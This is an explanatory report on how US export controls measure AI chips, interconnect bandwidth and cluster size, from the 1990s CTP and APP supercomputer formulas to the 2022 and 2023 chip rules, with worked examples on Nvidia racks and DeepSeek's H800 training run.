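# Wafer-scale and rack-scale AI systems under interconnect and cluster-size rules

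## What counts as a chip, a link and a cluster

A wafer-scale AI system uses a single processor that covers most of a silicon wafer, which other makers would cut into dozens of chips. A rack-scale system joins dozens of ordinary chips inside one cabinet so closely that they work almost as one machine. Cerebras's wafer-sized chips are an example of the first kind, and Nvidia's NVL72 is an example of the second. Tesla's Dojo, which joins 25 chips on one tile, is between the two. In all of these designs, the fast exchange of data between processors happens inside a single object.

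Several rules and proposals on AI hardware limit either how fast a chip may exchange data with other chips or how much linked computing power one cluster may contain. Any such rule needs a measuring boundary, and only links that cross it count toward the limit. The same machine can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the boundary surrounds the chip, the cabinet or the whole site.

### From the die to the data center

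A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the housing that holds one or more dies and connects them to a circuit board. US export law regulates the integrated circuit (IC), a term that can cover one die or several joined together. Boards slide into a rack, which is a data center cabinet, and a network of cables and switches connects the racks. Some designs replace the board with a tile, a panel of many dies with its own power and cooling.

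Data move fastest over the shortest distances, where designers can lay the most wires. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a 2026 rack with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the processors that do most AI work), provides current figures for most of these levels. The best public figure for the inside of a die is for a different Nvidia product, the Groq 3 chip. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*, a vendor's blog post, gives the chip's bandwidth to on-chip memory as about 80 terabytes per second (TB/s), which is good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

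| Level | What the link joins | Bandwidth | How counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Circuits and on-chip memory (Groq 3) | about 80 TB/s | direction not stated |
| Package | One GPU and its stacked memory | 19.2 TB/s | reads and writes together |
| Board | One central processor and its two GPUs | 1.8 TB/s | both directions |
| Rack | One GPU and the other GPUs | 3 TB/s | both directions |
| Data-center network | One GPU's share of the links leaving the rack | 0.45 TB/s | both directions |

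The package, board and rack figures come from Nvidia's specification page. Excluding the board row, bandwidth falls by a factor of four to seven with each step outward, and a GPU can exchange data with its own memory more than forty times faster than with another rack. The board row is an exception because its link serves the central processor, which needs less data; the GPUs exchange data with each other over NVLink, Nvidia's own interconnect.

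Older pages list some higher bandwidth figures for the same rack because Nvidia lowered them in the autumn of 2026 (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*). The Hungarian news item *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (PCWPlus) reports that memory bandwidth per GPU fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and the rack's total NVLink bandwidth from 260 to 216 TB/s, while its total data-center network bandwidth rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. Dividing 32.4 TB/s by the rack's 72 GPUs gives the 0.45 TB/s in the table.

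Engineers call the group of processors joined by the fastest links a scale-up domain, and the slower network between such groups a scale-out network. In the NVL72 the scale-up domain is the rack, but a domain can be smaller or larger. Nvidia's earlier H100 usually sits in servers of four or eight GPUs, each its own domain. Nvidia's (2022) introduction to the H100's design also describes switches that would extend NVLink to 256 GPUs across 32 servers. People use "cluster" even more loosely, both for a single domain and for a data center full of them.

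The number of chips in a rack depends on whether a chip means a package or a die. According to Glenn Lockwood's hardware notes, one Rubin package holds two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. The notes also give the rack's earlier name, NVL144. The rack's 72 packages hold 144 dies, so the earlier name counted each die as a GPU, and Nvidia renamed the product when it began counting packages instead.

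### Why training needs fast links, and why regulators noticed

An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, is small by current standards but has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 350 GB and would barely fit on five H100s. Training needs several times more memory because it also stores gradients and other running values for each parameter.

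So engineers split the model across processors. One common method cuts the matrices in each layer into slices and gives each processor a slice. The next layer needs the whole result, so at layer after layer the processors must all swap partial results before any of them can go on, and a slow link leaves expensive processors idle. Another method gives each group of processors a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data, so the groups need to combine their results only once per training step. Engineers generally keep traffic from the first method inside the scale-up domain and let traffic from the second cross the scale-out network.

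Some newer models rely more on the fast links. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-R1, each layer contains many specialised sub-networks, and each token (a word or piece of a word) goes to only a few of them. These sub-networks are on different GPUs, so any GPU may need to send data to any other, as Nvidia explains in a post on Vera Rubin.

It is harder to establish how much the links matter for a fixed chip. Before the H100 shipped, Nvidia projected that its NVLink switches would in some cases triple performance on the largest workloads compared with the same chips on InfiniBand, a standard data-center network. This was a seller's forecast for favourable cases, but the way a model is split across chips also suggests that better links alone would bring a large gain.

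A cap on link speed makes it harder to combine many chips into one large machine, but has little effect on someone who uses a single chip for graphics or a small model. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this approach in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which combined a test of computing power with a test of whether a chip's links reached 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). A year later, BIS (2023) replaced both tests with measures of computing power alone. It justified the controls by citing the role of advanced chips and supercomputing capacity in weapons development and high-tech surveillance, including through AI models trained on such chips.

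A rule can also cap cluster size. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its AI diffusion rule, which targeted "large clusters" of advanced chips as well as individual chips. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, cites the agency's later announcement of the rule's rescission.

### Total processing performance and performance density

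The American measure of a chip's computing power is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Chip makers count this as two operations in their datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS is usually the "teraflops" figure they advertise. Bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The formula adds up the performance of all the processing units on the IC. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value it reaches at any of them.

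For the H100, Nvidia's product page lists 3,958 teraflops at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and a footnote in the datasheet from Nvidia (2024) halves it for ordinary work. The export rule uses the ordinary, or dense, figure:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, and 989.5 × 16 is again 15,832. Multiplying by bit length cancels the apparent gain from using shorter numbers.

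Performance density is TPP divided by "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area takes in every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all advanced chips, and leaves out memory dies. The H100 has one such die, of 814 mm²:

15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.45

The strictest tier of the control covers any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density is 5.92 or more. The H100 exceeds both 4,800 and 5.92 by a factor of more than three. A chip exactly at both of those thresholds would have an area of 811 mm² (4,800 divided by 5.92), almost the size of the H100's die. A smaller chip reaches the density threshold before it reaches a TPP of 4,800, so a maker can't escape the control simply by splitting a powerful design into halves or thirds. However, neither test covers chips with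 a TPP below 1,600.

Analysts add up the TPP of the chips in a group to get an aggregate TPP. Dividing this by 15,832 converts it to H100-equivalents, which are easier to picture.

### Figures that look alike

Most errors in applying these rules come from datasheets whose numbers are accurate but calculated on a different basis from the rule's. For example, the H100's headline teraflops assume sparsity, and multiplying them by eight gives 31,664 TPP, twice the 15,832 that counts under the rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters can ask for case-by-case review of sales to China if a chip stays below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The H100, with 3,350 GB/s of bandwidth, is below both limits, but the sparse figure would wrongly put it above the TPP limit.

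A chip's bandwidth figure also depends on whether one or both directions are counted. PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, carries 64 GB/s each way on the H100, which Nvidia lists as 128 GB/s. The 900 GB/s that Nvidia gives for the H100's NVLink is also a two-way total, since the company describes it as seven times PCIe. Together, the two links carry 514 GB/s one way and 1,028 GB/s both ways, so the H100 exceeds a 600 GB/s limit only if both directions are counted. BIS counts both. Its 2026 rule defines interconnect bandwidth as the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" over all of an IC's inputs and outputs, and an older, milder entry in the control list uses nearly the same phrase for a threshold of 150 GB/s.

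Network equipment makers quote speeds in gigabits or terabits per second, abbreviated with a small b. A byte, abbreviated with a capital B, is eight bits, so misreading Tb/s as TB/s overstates a speed eightfold. The network card for each Rubin GPU runs at 1.6 Tb/s, which is 0.2 TB/s one way and 0.4 TB/s counting both directions. Seventy-two cards total 28.8 TB/s in both directions, the figure Nvidia first published for the rack.

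### Eight chips, or one

With careful units, a harder difficulty remains. An invented example shows it in its simplest form.

In a hypothetical system, eight identical chips each have a TPP of 1,500 and a 100 mm² die. Each chip has a 100 GB/s link to each of the other seven and a 25 GB/s link to the outside world, counting both directions, so 725 GB/s crosses its edge. If the maker instead prints the same circuits side by side on a single 800 mm² die, the 28 links between the chips become internal wires, and only the eight outside links still cross the die's edge.

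| | Eight small chips | One large chip |
|---|---|---|
| Total TPP | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Performance density | 15 | 15 |
| Number of devices | 8 | 1 |
| TPP per device | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Bandwidth at each device's edge, both directions | 725 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

The large chip can do everything the eight small ones could, and probably a little more, because wires on a die are faster than links between packages. Yet a rule that capped link speed at 600 GB/s, or one that allowed no more than, say, four tightly linked devices, would catch the eight chips and pass the large one. A test of TPP per chip would do the opposite, because each small chip falls below the 1,600 floor and the large one is well above 4,800. Only the totals are the same, at about three-quarters of an H100-equivalent for either version.

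The maker could get the same effect without a bigger die by mounting the eight dies, unchanged, in one package. The 2026 definition of interconnect bandwidth excludes traffic to "other ICs on the same package", so the 28 internal links again don't count. The counted bandwidth is 25 GB/s if each die is a separate IC and 200 GB/s if the whole package is one. BIS's wording supports both readings. The 2026 definition refers to several ICs in a package, while the 2025 text uses a single transistor total for the "final packaged IC". The figure matters little for now, because the 2026 rule requires exporters to report interconnect bandwidth and have a laboratory check it, but sets no ceiling on it. A future cap that used the same definition would have the same gap.

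A rack moves the boundary for measuring bandwidth further out. A Vera Rubin NVL72 has 216 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth when measured at the edge of each GPU package. At the edge of the cabinet, only the data-center network's 32.4 TB/s counts, because the NVLink traffic stays inside.

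## Older supercomputer export rules that added up processors

By 1991, US export law controlled whole computers by adding up the performance of their processors, however the maker had packaged them. This avoided a weakness of rules that assess each chip separately, where the result changes if a maker moves the same circuits from eight chips to one. Until 2006, the measure also gave less weight to processors joined by slow links.

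The main entry for these controls is Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4A003, which covers digital computers. The thresholds come largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (40 in 2006) that agree on common lists of sensitive goods.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 to April 2006 the measure for computers was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which exporters stated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list, sets out the method in its October 2001 version. The exporter starts with each computing element, typically one arithmetic unit, and multiplies its rate of operations by a factor for the length of the numbers it handles:

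TP = rate × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

TP stands for theoretical performance. A 64-bit element keeps its full rate, and a 32-bit element keeps two-thirds of it. The exporter then adds up the elements, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The first element counts in full, and every other element is discounted by a coefficient C. If the elements share one memory, C is 0.75 for all of them. If they have separate memories and exchange data over channels, C depends on the speed of those channels:

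Cᵢ = base × min(Sᵢ ÷ 20, 1)

Sᵢ is the combined maximum data rate, in megabytes per second (MB/s), of all channels connected to element i. The base falls as the machine grows, presumably because larger machines lose more time to communication.

| Element's place in the sum | Base |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 |
| 257 and above | 0.30 |

As a small example, take four identical elements of 40 MTOPS, each with its own memory and channels that carry 10 MB/s in total. Since 10 ÷ 20 is 0.5, C is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the machine's CTP is 40 + 3 × 0.375 × 40 = 85 MTOPS. Other connections give other totals for the same four elements:

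| Connection | CTP |
|---|---|
| Local area network | 40 MTOPS |
| Channels of 10 MB/s per element | 85 MTOPS |
| Channels of 20 MB/s or more per element | 130 MTOPS |
| Shared memory | 130 MTOPS |

The first row is 40 because the rules did not allow exporters to add up elements that only a local area network connected.

Chip boundaries did not affect the calculation. Under a note to the formula, one chip or circuit board could contain several computing elements. The eight small chips and the single large chip in the earlier example have the same elements, connected by links far faster than 20 MB/s, so they would have the same CTP.

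However, raising link speed above 20 MB/s added nothing to the CTP score, and another note waived the link-speed term for elements 2 to 12 if each exceeded 50 MTOPS. The same 2001 list separately controlled equipment for links above 1.25 GB/s, more than sixty times the 20 MB/s cutoff. A Rubin GPU's share of the links leaving its rack is 450 GB/s in both directions, more than 20,000 times that cutoff.

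The division between shared and separate memory also broke down with non-uniform memory access (NUMA), a design in which a processor can use all the memory in the machine but reaches the memory on its own board faster than the rest. It was unclear which method applied to these machines. For 512 identical elements with fast channels, the shared-memory method gives about 384 times the score of one element, and the separate-memory method about 207 times. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2003 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2004) settled the matter by telling exporters to use the separate-memory method for NUMA machines, which all the major manufacturers were selling by then.

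### Weighted teraflops

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the Wassenaar states had agreed on the previous December:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or longer, in trillions per second. A processor that can't handle such numbers has an R of zero. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

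A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, passing them through its stages in sequence. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* compares this to an assembly line. In 2006 such processors powered expensive special-order machines from makers such as Cray and NEC. They generally achieved a larger share of their peak speed on scientific programs than ordinary processors did, so their weight was three times as high. The bureau called the 0.3 a "rough approximation" of the difference. One fixed discount for each type of processor thus replaced CTP's discounts for link speed and machine size.

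The bureau objected mainly that CTP rated clusters of cheap processors on a par with vector supercomputers. Ordinary chips had also gained multimedia instructions that work on short numbers, and counting these overstated a system's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The calculation sometimes required confidential design details, and even experts struggled to agree on the result. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that computer makers also objected to MTOPS as a benchmark.

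One option was to improve the link term. Since 1999, people had suggested formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, or just counting processors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every alternative either was hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. The formula therefore no longer included link speed, and only the type of link still mattered.

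Exporters had to add up processors that shared memory and were specially designed to gain performance by working together. They also had to add up processors with separate memories that worked together through "specially designed hardware". They were not to add up processors connected by local area networks or by shared input/output connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) applied these rules to specific products. Exporters did not have to add up processors connected by industry-standard networks such as Ethernet, InfiniBand and PCI, but they did have to add up those connected by proprietary networks such as SGI's NUMAlink and IBM's High Performance Switch. The guide described this as consistent with past practice under Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP).

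The guide's examples show how much depended on the network. One processor core in an AMD Opteron chip ran at 2.6 GHz and completed two operations per cycle:

0.3 × 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00156 WT

| System | Processors | Network | APP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opteron cluster | 4 per server, any number of servers | Ethernet | 0.00624 WT |
| Cray XT3 (Opteron) | 1,024 | Cray's own | 1.597 WT |
| SGI Altix 4700 (Itanium 2), one node | 512 | NUMAlink | 0.983 WT |
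| SGI Altix 4700 (Itanium 2), 20 nodes | 10,240 | NUMAlink within nodes, InfiniBand between them | 0.983 WT |

The control applied above 0.75 WT. The Cray scored more than twice that, but an Ethernet cluster with the same 1,024 processors scored 1/256 as much as the Cray, far below the threshold. Passing the threshold took 481 of these Opteron processors on a proprietary network, or 53 of the vector processors in NEC's SX-8.

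Like CTP, APP did not depend on packaging. Under the guide, a processor could consist of several chips, one chip or "a fraction of a chip". But APP added processors together only if a proprietary network connected them. If the maker of the eight small chips joined them with PCI, only one would count, whereas the single large chip would count in full. On a Vera Rubin NVL72, the 2006 guidance would count all 72 GPUs, because NVLink is Nvidia's own interconnect. The count would stop where a standard network such as InfiniBand leaves the rack, which is also where engineers draw the boundary of a scale-up domain.

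### ECCN 4A003.g and the backplane

Entry 4A003 has separate paragraphs for computers and for the equipment that joins them. Paragraph b covers computers above the APP limit. Paragraph c covers circuit boards designed to be combined into a machine above the limit, so exporters can't avoid the control by shipping a supercomputer in pieces. Paragraph c excludes boards made for a product family whose largest configuration stays within the limit.

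In 2001 and 2006, paragraph g of the US text covered equipment specially designed for "external interconnection" of computers at more than 1.25 GB/s. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department publishes a control list with the same entry number and wording from 2010. Its paragraph g covers equipment specially designed for "aggregating the performance" of computers through external links with "unidirectional data rates exceeding 2.0 Gbyte/s per link". This limit counts one direction of one link, so it is not comparable with the two-way totals in the US chip rule of 2026.

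Both the American and Hong Kong versions exempt internal connections and give backplanes and buses as examples. A backplane is the panel at the back of a cabinet or chassis that the boards plug into, and a bus is a shared set of wires inside a computer. The American note also exempts passive equipment and "network access controllers".

The exemption made sense as long as paragraph b controlled computers by their APP. Everything on a backplane belonged to one computer, whose APP already included all of its processors. A separate control was necessary only for equipment that could join several computers, each below the limit, into a larger system.

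Nvidia's NVL72 runs its fastest links over a backplane. According to the figures Nvidia has listed since lowering them in autumn 2026, a Rubin GPU exchanges 3 TB/s over NVLink, or 1.5 TB/s in each direction. Keeping each link down to 2.0 GB/s would take 750 links per GPU. If the rack is one computer, these links are internal and the exemption applies to them. If each removable tray is a computer, the backplane joins separate computers and looks much more like the equipment that paragraph g was written to control. BIS does not appear to have published a classification that settles the point. The first reading seems more natural, since the note names backplanes and Nvidia sells the rack as a unit.

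On that reading, only paragraph b can apply to the rack, and paragraph b counts 64-bit arithmetic. AI training mostly uses shorter numbers. A processor that handles only these shorter numbers has an APP of zero, and so does a rack full of them, no matter how fast its backplane is.

### Controls on one chip and controls on many

The newer entries for AI hardware, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers, count operations on short numbers, but TPP adds up only the processing units on one IC. 4A090 extends the control to what the Bureau of Industry and Security described in 2023 as "computer commodities that contain such ICs", so a computer falls under it because of a chip inside. Adding more chips that are each below the limit does not change the computer's status, whereas under APP every extra processor on a proprietary network raises the total.

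A machine can escape both kinds of control. Suppose the eight chips of 1,500 TPP in the earlier example have no 64-bit arithmetic and sit on one backplane. Each is below the 1,600 TPP floor in 3A090, their joint APP is zero, and paragraph g exempts the backplane. A maker could add hundreds more chips without changing any of these results, although the separate "supercomputer" definition of 2022, which does depend on total computing power, might then apply.

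### Why the thresholds kept rising

Until early 1994, US rules classed any computer of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). The general control level for computers rose even faster than that date suggests:

| Date | Control level |
|---|---|
| Until 1998 | 260 MTOPS |
| From 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| October 2001 list | 6,500 MTOPS |
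| Until 10 December 2003 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| From 10 December 2003 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The last increase comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The level had risen more than 700-fold in about six years. License thresholds for particular countries could rise before the level on the list did. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported that in August 2000 the president had already announced a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS for countries like Russia and China. It also reported concern that fast-improving hardware was making the controls ineffective.

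The limit kept rising under the new formula. The bureau chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines, and a lower limit would have controlled what China could build anyway. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* records that the government was raising the limit again by 2011, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it once more. Each change was slow because the Wassenaar states had to agree and a US law for the 1998 fiscal year required the president to report to Congress 60 days before changing the level at which exports to certain countries needed a license.

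Any fixed limit on computing power goes out of date as chips improve, including a limit on a single chip, so rising thresholds are a poor argument against adding up processors. The old rules were right to count processors that worked together, because a maker could not change the total by dividing the silicon differently. Their weakness was how they judged whether processors worked together. CTP compared every link with a speed of 20 MB/s, which neither the 2001 nor the 2006 text changed. APP relied on the difference between proprietary and standard networks, which was a reasonable guide to performance in 2006, but the standard network card for a Rubin GPU now carries 200 GB/s in each direction, a hundred times the limit in Hong Kong's paragraph g.

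A link term could have lasted longer if it had compared link speed with the speed of the connected processors, since both improve over time. In 2006 the objection to such a term was that regulators would need confidential data from manufacturers. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia publishes its link speeds and the 2026 chip rule requires some exporters to report interconnect bandwidth.

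## The 2022 chip rule and its 600 GB/s test

The 2006 supercomputer formula left out link speed. In October 2022 BIS brought link speed back in a new entry for single chips, 3A090, which covered a chip only if it both computed fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Thea Kendler, who headed export administration at the agency, explained the two conditions to exporters the following week in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (Kendler, 2022). She said the measures should reach only the most advanced chips and supercomputers then in existence.

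### Fast computing and fast links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set the link threshold at 600 GB/s, counting both directions of every connection, including PCIe. The total excludes traffic to "volatile memories", which lose their contents without power and include the memory stacks next to a GPU. Without this exemption, Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, would have exceeded the threshold even with no links to other chips, because it exchanges 2,039 GB/s with its own memory.

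The rule also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the transfer rate, so a maker could not avoid the rule with a software lock that a customer might remove. BIS used the highest rate given in the maker's manual or brochure.

The computing threshold was 4,800. The exporter multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the bit length of the operation, so a chip reached the threshold with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits.

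BIS seems to have set both thresholds at or just below the A100's specifications. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) lists the chip at 312 teraflops and 600 GB/s of NVLink. Multiplying 312 teraflops by 16 bits gives 4,992, which is 4 percent above the computing threshold, and the NVLink figure equals the link threshold.

The A100 was already restricted by then. In a question at Kendler's briefing, an exporter mentioned letters that BIS had sent to Nvidia and AMD several weeks earlier, and named the A100, the H100 and AMD's MI250 and MI250X as the affected chips. Kendler declined to comment on the letters. From 21 October 2022, chips under 3A090 needed a license for China, and BIS presumed that it would deny most applications.

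### The lower tier

A chip that stayed below either threshold usually fell under a much milder entry, 3A991.p. This entry covers chips with 8 TOPS or more at any bit length, or with a transfer rate of 150 GB/s or more. The A100 has 39 times the required 8 TOPS. A networking chip that does no arithmetic of the kind TOPS measures could qualify on its transfer rate alone, if no more specific entry covered it.

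But BIS controls 3A991.p only for anti-terrorism reasons. Ordinary sales therefore required a license for countries such as Iran, Syria and North Korea, but not for China.

The same entry still contains a much older link test. Paragraph 3A991.a.3 covers microprocessors with more than one port for connecting parallel processors at 2.5 MB/s, which is 1/240,000 of 600 GB/s.

### The A800 and H800

Because 3A090 applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could keep selling to China by reducing either computing power or link speed, and it chose link speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the resulting A800 and H800 as basically identical to the A100 and H100, apart from lower input/output bandwidth and, on the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic.

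*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the H800's NVLink bandwidth as 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. The table is based on the assumption that the H800 kept the H100's PCIe connection.

| Chip | Bits × TOPS | NVLink | PCIe | Total, both directions | Under 3A090 in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 664 GB/s | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s | Yes |
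| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 528 GB/s | No |

NVLink bandwidth comes in fixed steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 18 links of 50 GB/s each on the H100 and 12 links on the A100. At 400 GB/s, the H800 had the equivalent of eight links. A ninth would have brought its total, including PCIe, to 578 GB/s, still under the limit. The A800 could keep at most ten of the A100's twelve links, because eleven plus PCIe would total 614 GB/s.

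The H800 still had more than three times the computing power of the rule's threshold. Its slower 64-bit arithmetic made no difference under 3A090, which used a chip's highest score at any bit length. The slowdown probably had more to do with the separate control on supercomputers, which starts at 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) of 64-bit arithmetic. AI training makes little use of 64-bit arithmetic.

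### Training a large model on H800s

The best public evidence on how much the slower links hurt performance comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token.

DeepSeek's servers each hold eight GPUs. Within a server, NVLink carries 200 GB/s in each direction, of which the company's engineers could use about 160. Each GPU also has an InfiniBand card that carries 50 GB/s each way between servers. Zhao and colleagues report several changes they made to work with these speeds.

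DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across processors, during training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to limited NVLink bandwidth. The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adds that careful memory savings made it possible. DeepSeek divided the layers among 16 groups of GPUs, each passing its results to the next, and spread each layer's experts (specialised sub-networks) over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

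With the experts spread across servers, tokens had to travel between servers to reach them, and this communication took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe that computes on one batch of data while another is in transit, and they report that it hides the communication time almost completely.

DeepSeek also changed the model. V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, which could sit in eight different servers, so DeepSeek restricted the choice to experts in at most four servers. A GPU sends the token once to each of those servers over InfiniBand, and NVLink carries it to the experts within each server. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers.

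During training, up to 20 of each GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do its computing, were dedicated to moving data. Nvidia's introduction to the H100 lists 132 of these blocks, so this was up to about 15 percent of them.

The 600 GB/s rule did not cause all of this. The lowest-bandwidth link in DeepSeek's system was the InfiniBand network, and American buyers have the same one. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the same type of 400-gigabit card for the H200, a chip Nvidia never slowed down for China. An H100 cluster would also have needed something like DualPipe to train this model with its experts spread over eight servers.

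The technical report suggests that NVLink had capacity to spare. NVLink delivers 160 GB/s and InfiniBand 50, so each token that arrives at a server can go on to 160 ÷ 50 = 3.2 experts there before NVLink becomes the slower of the two. With four servers per token, that allows almost 13 experts, and V3 uses eight. Once DeepSeek had designed the model around the H800, faster NVLink would have sped up this part of the work very little. The company mainly lost the freedom to choose another design, including one with tensor parallelism.

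The training run achieved 43.7 percent of the chips' peak speed. This figure somewhat overstates the run's efficiency, because DeepSeek calculated it against the 16-bit peak but did most of its matrix multiplication at 8 bits, where the chip can run twice as fast. Nobody has published the same run on H100s, so the exact slowdown from the slower links is unknown. DeepSeek also has an interest in showing what its engineers can do with restricted hardware. Still, the cut did not prevent the company from training a leading model, and the number of chips may have held it back more. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

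Link speed probably matters more when a company serves a finished model to users. Zhao and colleagues estimate the fastest possible speed for V3 if every GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token consists of about 7,000 numbers. These travel to nine experts (eight chosen and one shared) at one byte per number and return at two bytes:

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

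Each of the model's 61 layers needs twice this time, so all of them together take 14.8 milliseconds, which limits a user to 67 tokens per second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, with 900 GB/s each way, would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues stress that this is theoretical and that they have not tested it.

The same formula gives 271 tokens per second at the H800's NVLink speed and 610 at the H100's, but only if NVLink connects every GPU that holds an expert. In eight-GPU servers, it connected only the GPUs within each server. A cap on link speed would harm users of today's racks more than it harmed DeepSeek, because the fast links in those racks join 72 GPUs.

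### October 2023: the link test disappears

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assessed the slower links well before DeepSeek published anything about V3. In its October 2023 revision, BIS wrote that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. The revision, which took effect on 17 November 2023, removed the transfer rate from 3A090 and introduced TPP and performance density.

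The A800 and H800 both score above 4,800 TPP, so they fell under the rule once BIS removed the interconnect bandwidth test. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* reports that officials expected the change to restrict both chips, but attributes this to the new density threshold, which was not needed to restrict them.

For most chips, TPP gives the same number as bits × TOPS, but its definition removes an ambiguity about bit length. The 2022 rule used the bit length of the longest input or output of an operation, while TPP uses only the longest input to the multiplication. DeepSeek's matrix multiplications, for example, take 8-bit inputs and produce 16-bit or 32-bit results. Under a literal reading of the 2022 rule, an H800 doing this work could have scored 1,979 × 16 = 31,664 or more, instead of 15,832. BIS conceded in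 its replies to public comments that the old calculation was ambiguous.

The revised entry has two tiers. Paragraph a is the strict one, and paragraph b covers weaker chips. A chip's place depends on both measures:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Outside | Outside | b | a |
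| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Outside | b | b | a |
| 4,800 or more | a | a | a | a |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800. For data-center chips in tier b, BIS created a license exception that requires exporters to notify the agency before shipping to China and gives it 25 days to object. Data-center chips in tier a need a license, with a presumption of denial for China.

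Under the density thresholds, a chip needs a large area of advanced silicon to stay outside the controls. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 1,500 mm² to keep its density below 1.6, and one just under 4,800 needs about 3,000 mm². The H100's die is 814 mm². Above 4,800, a chip is controlled regardless of its area, which is one reason the result is clear for a wafer-size chip.

BIS said the density test was meant to keep buyers from purchasing "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" and combining them to match the power of a restricted chip. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called such tactics "chiplet workarounds". A chiplet is a small die that a chipmaker combines with others.

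This reasoning is odd because small chips can replace a large one only if fast links join them, yet BIS stopped measuring links in the same rule that it justified by the danger of combining chips. The density test makes the workaround more expensive, since the buyer must pay for more silicon to get the same computing power, but it doesn't limit how well chips combine. BIS still had a good practical reason to replace the link test with the density test. Nvidia had given up more than half of the H100's NVLink bandwidth and still had a product that a leading laboratory could use, whereas giving up computing power would hurt the product more.

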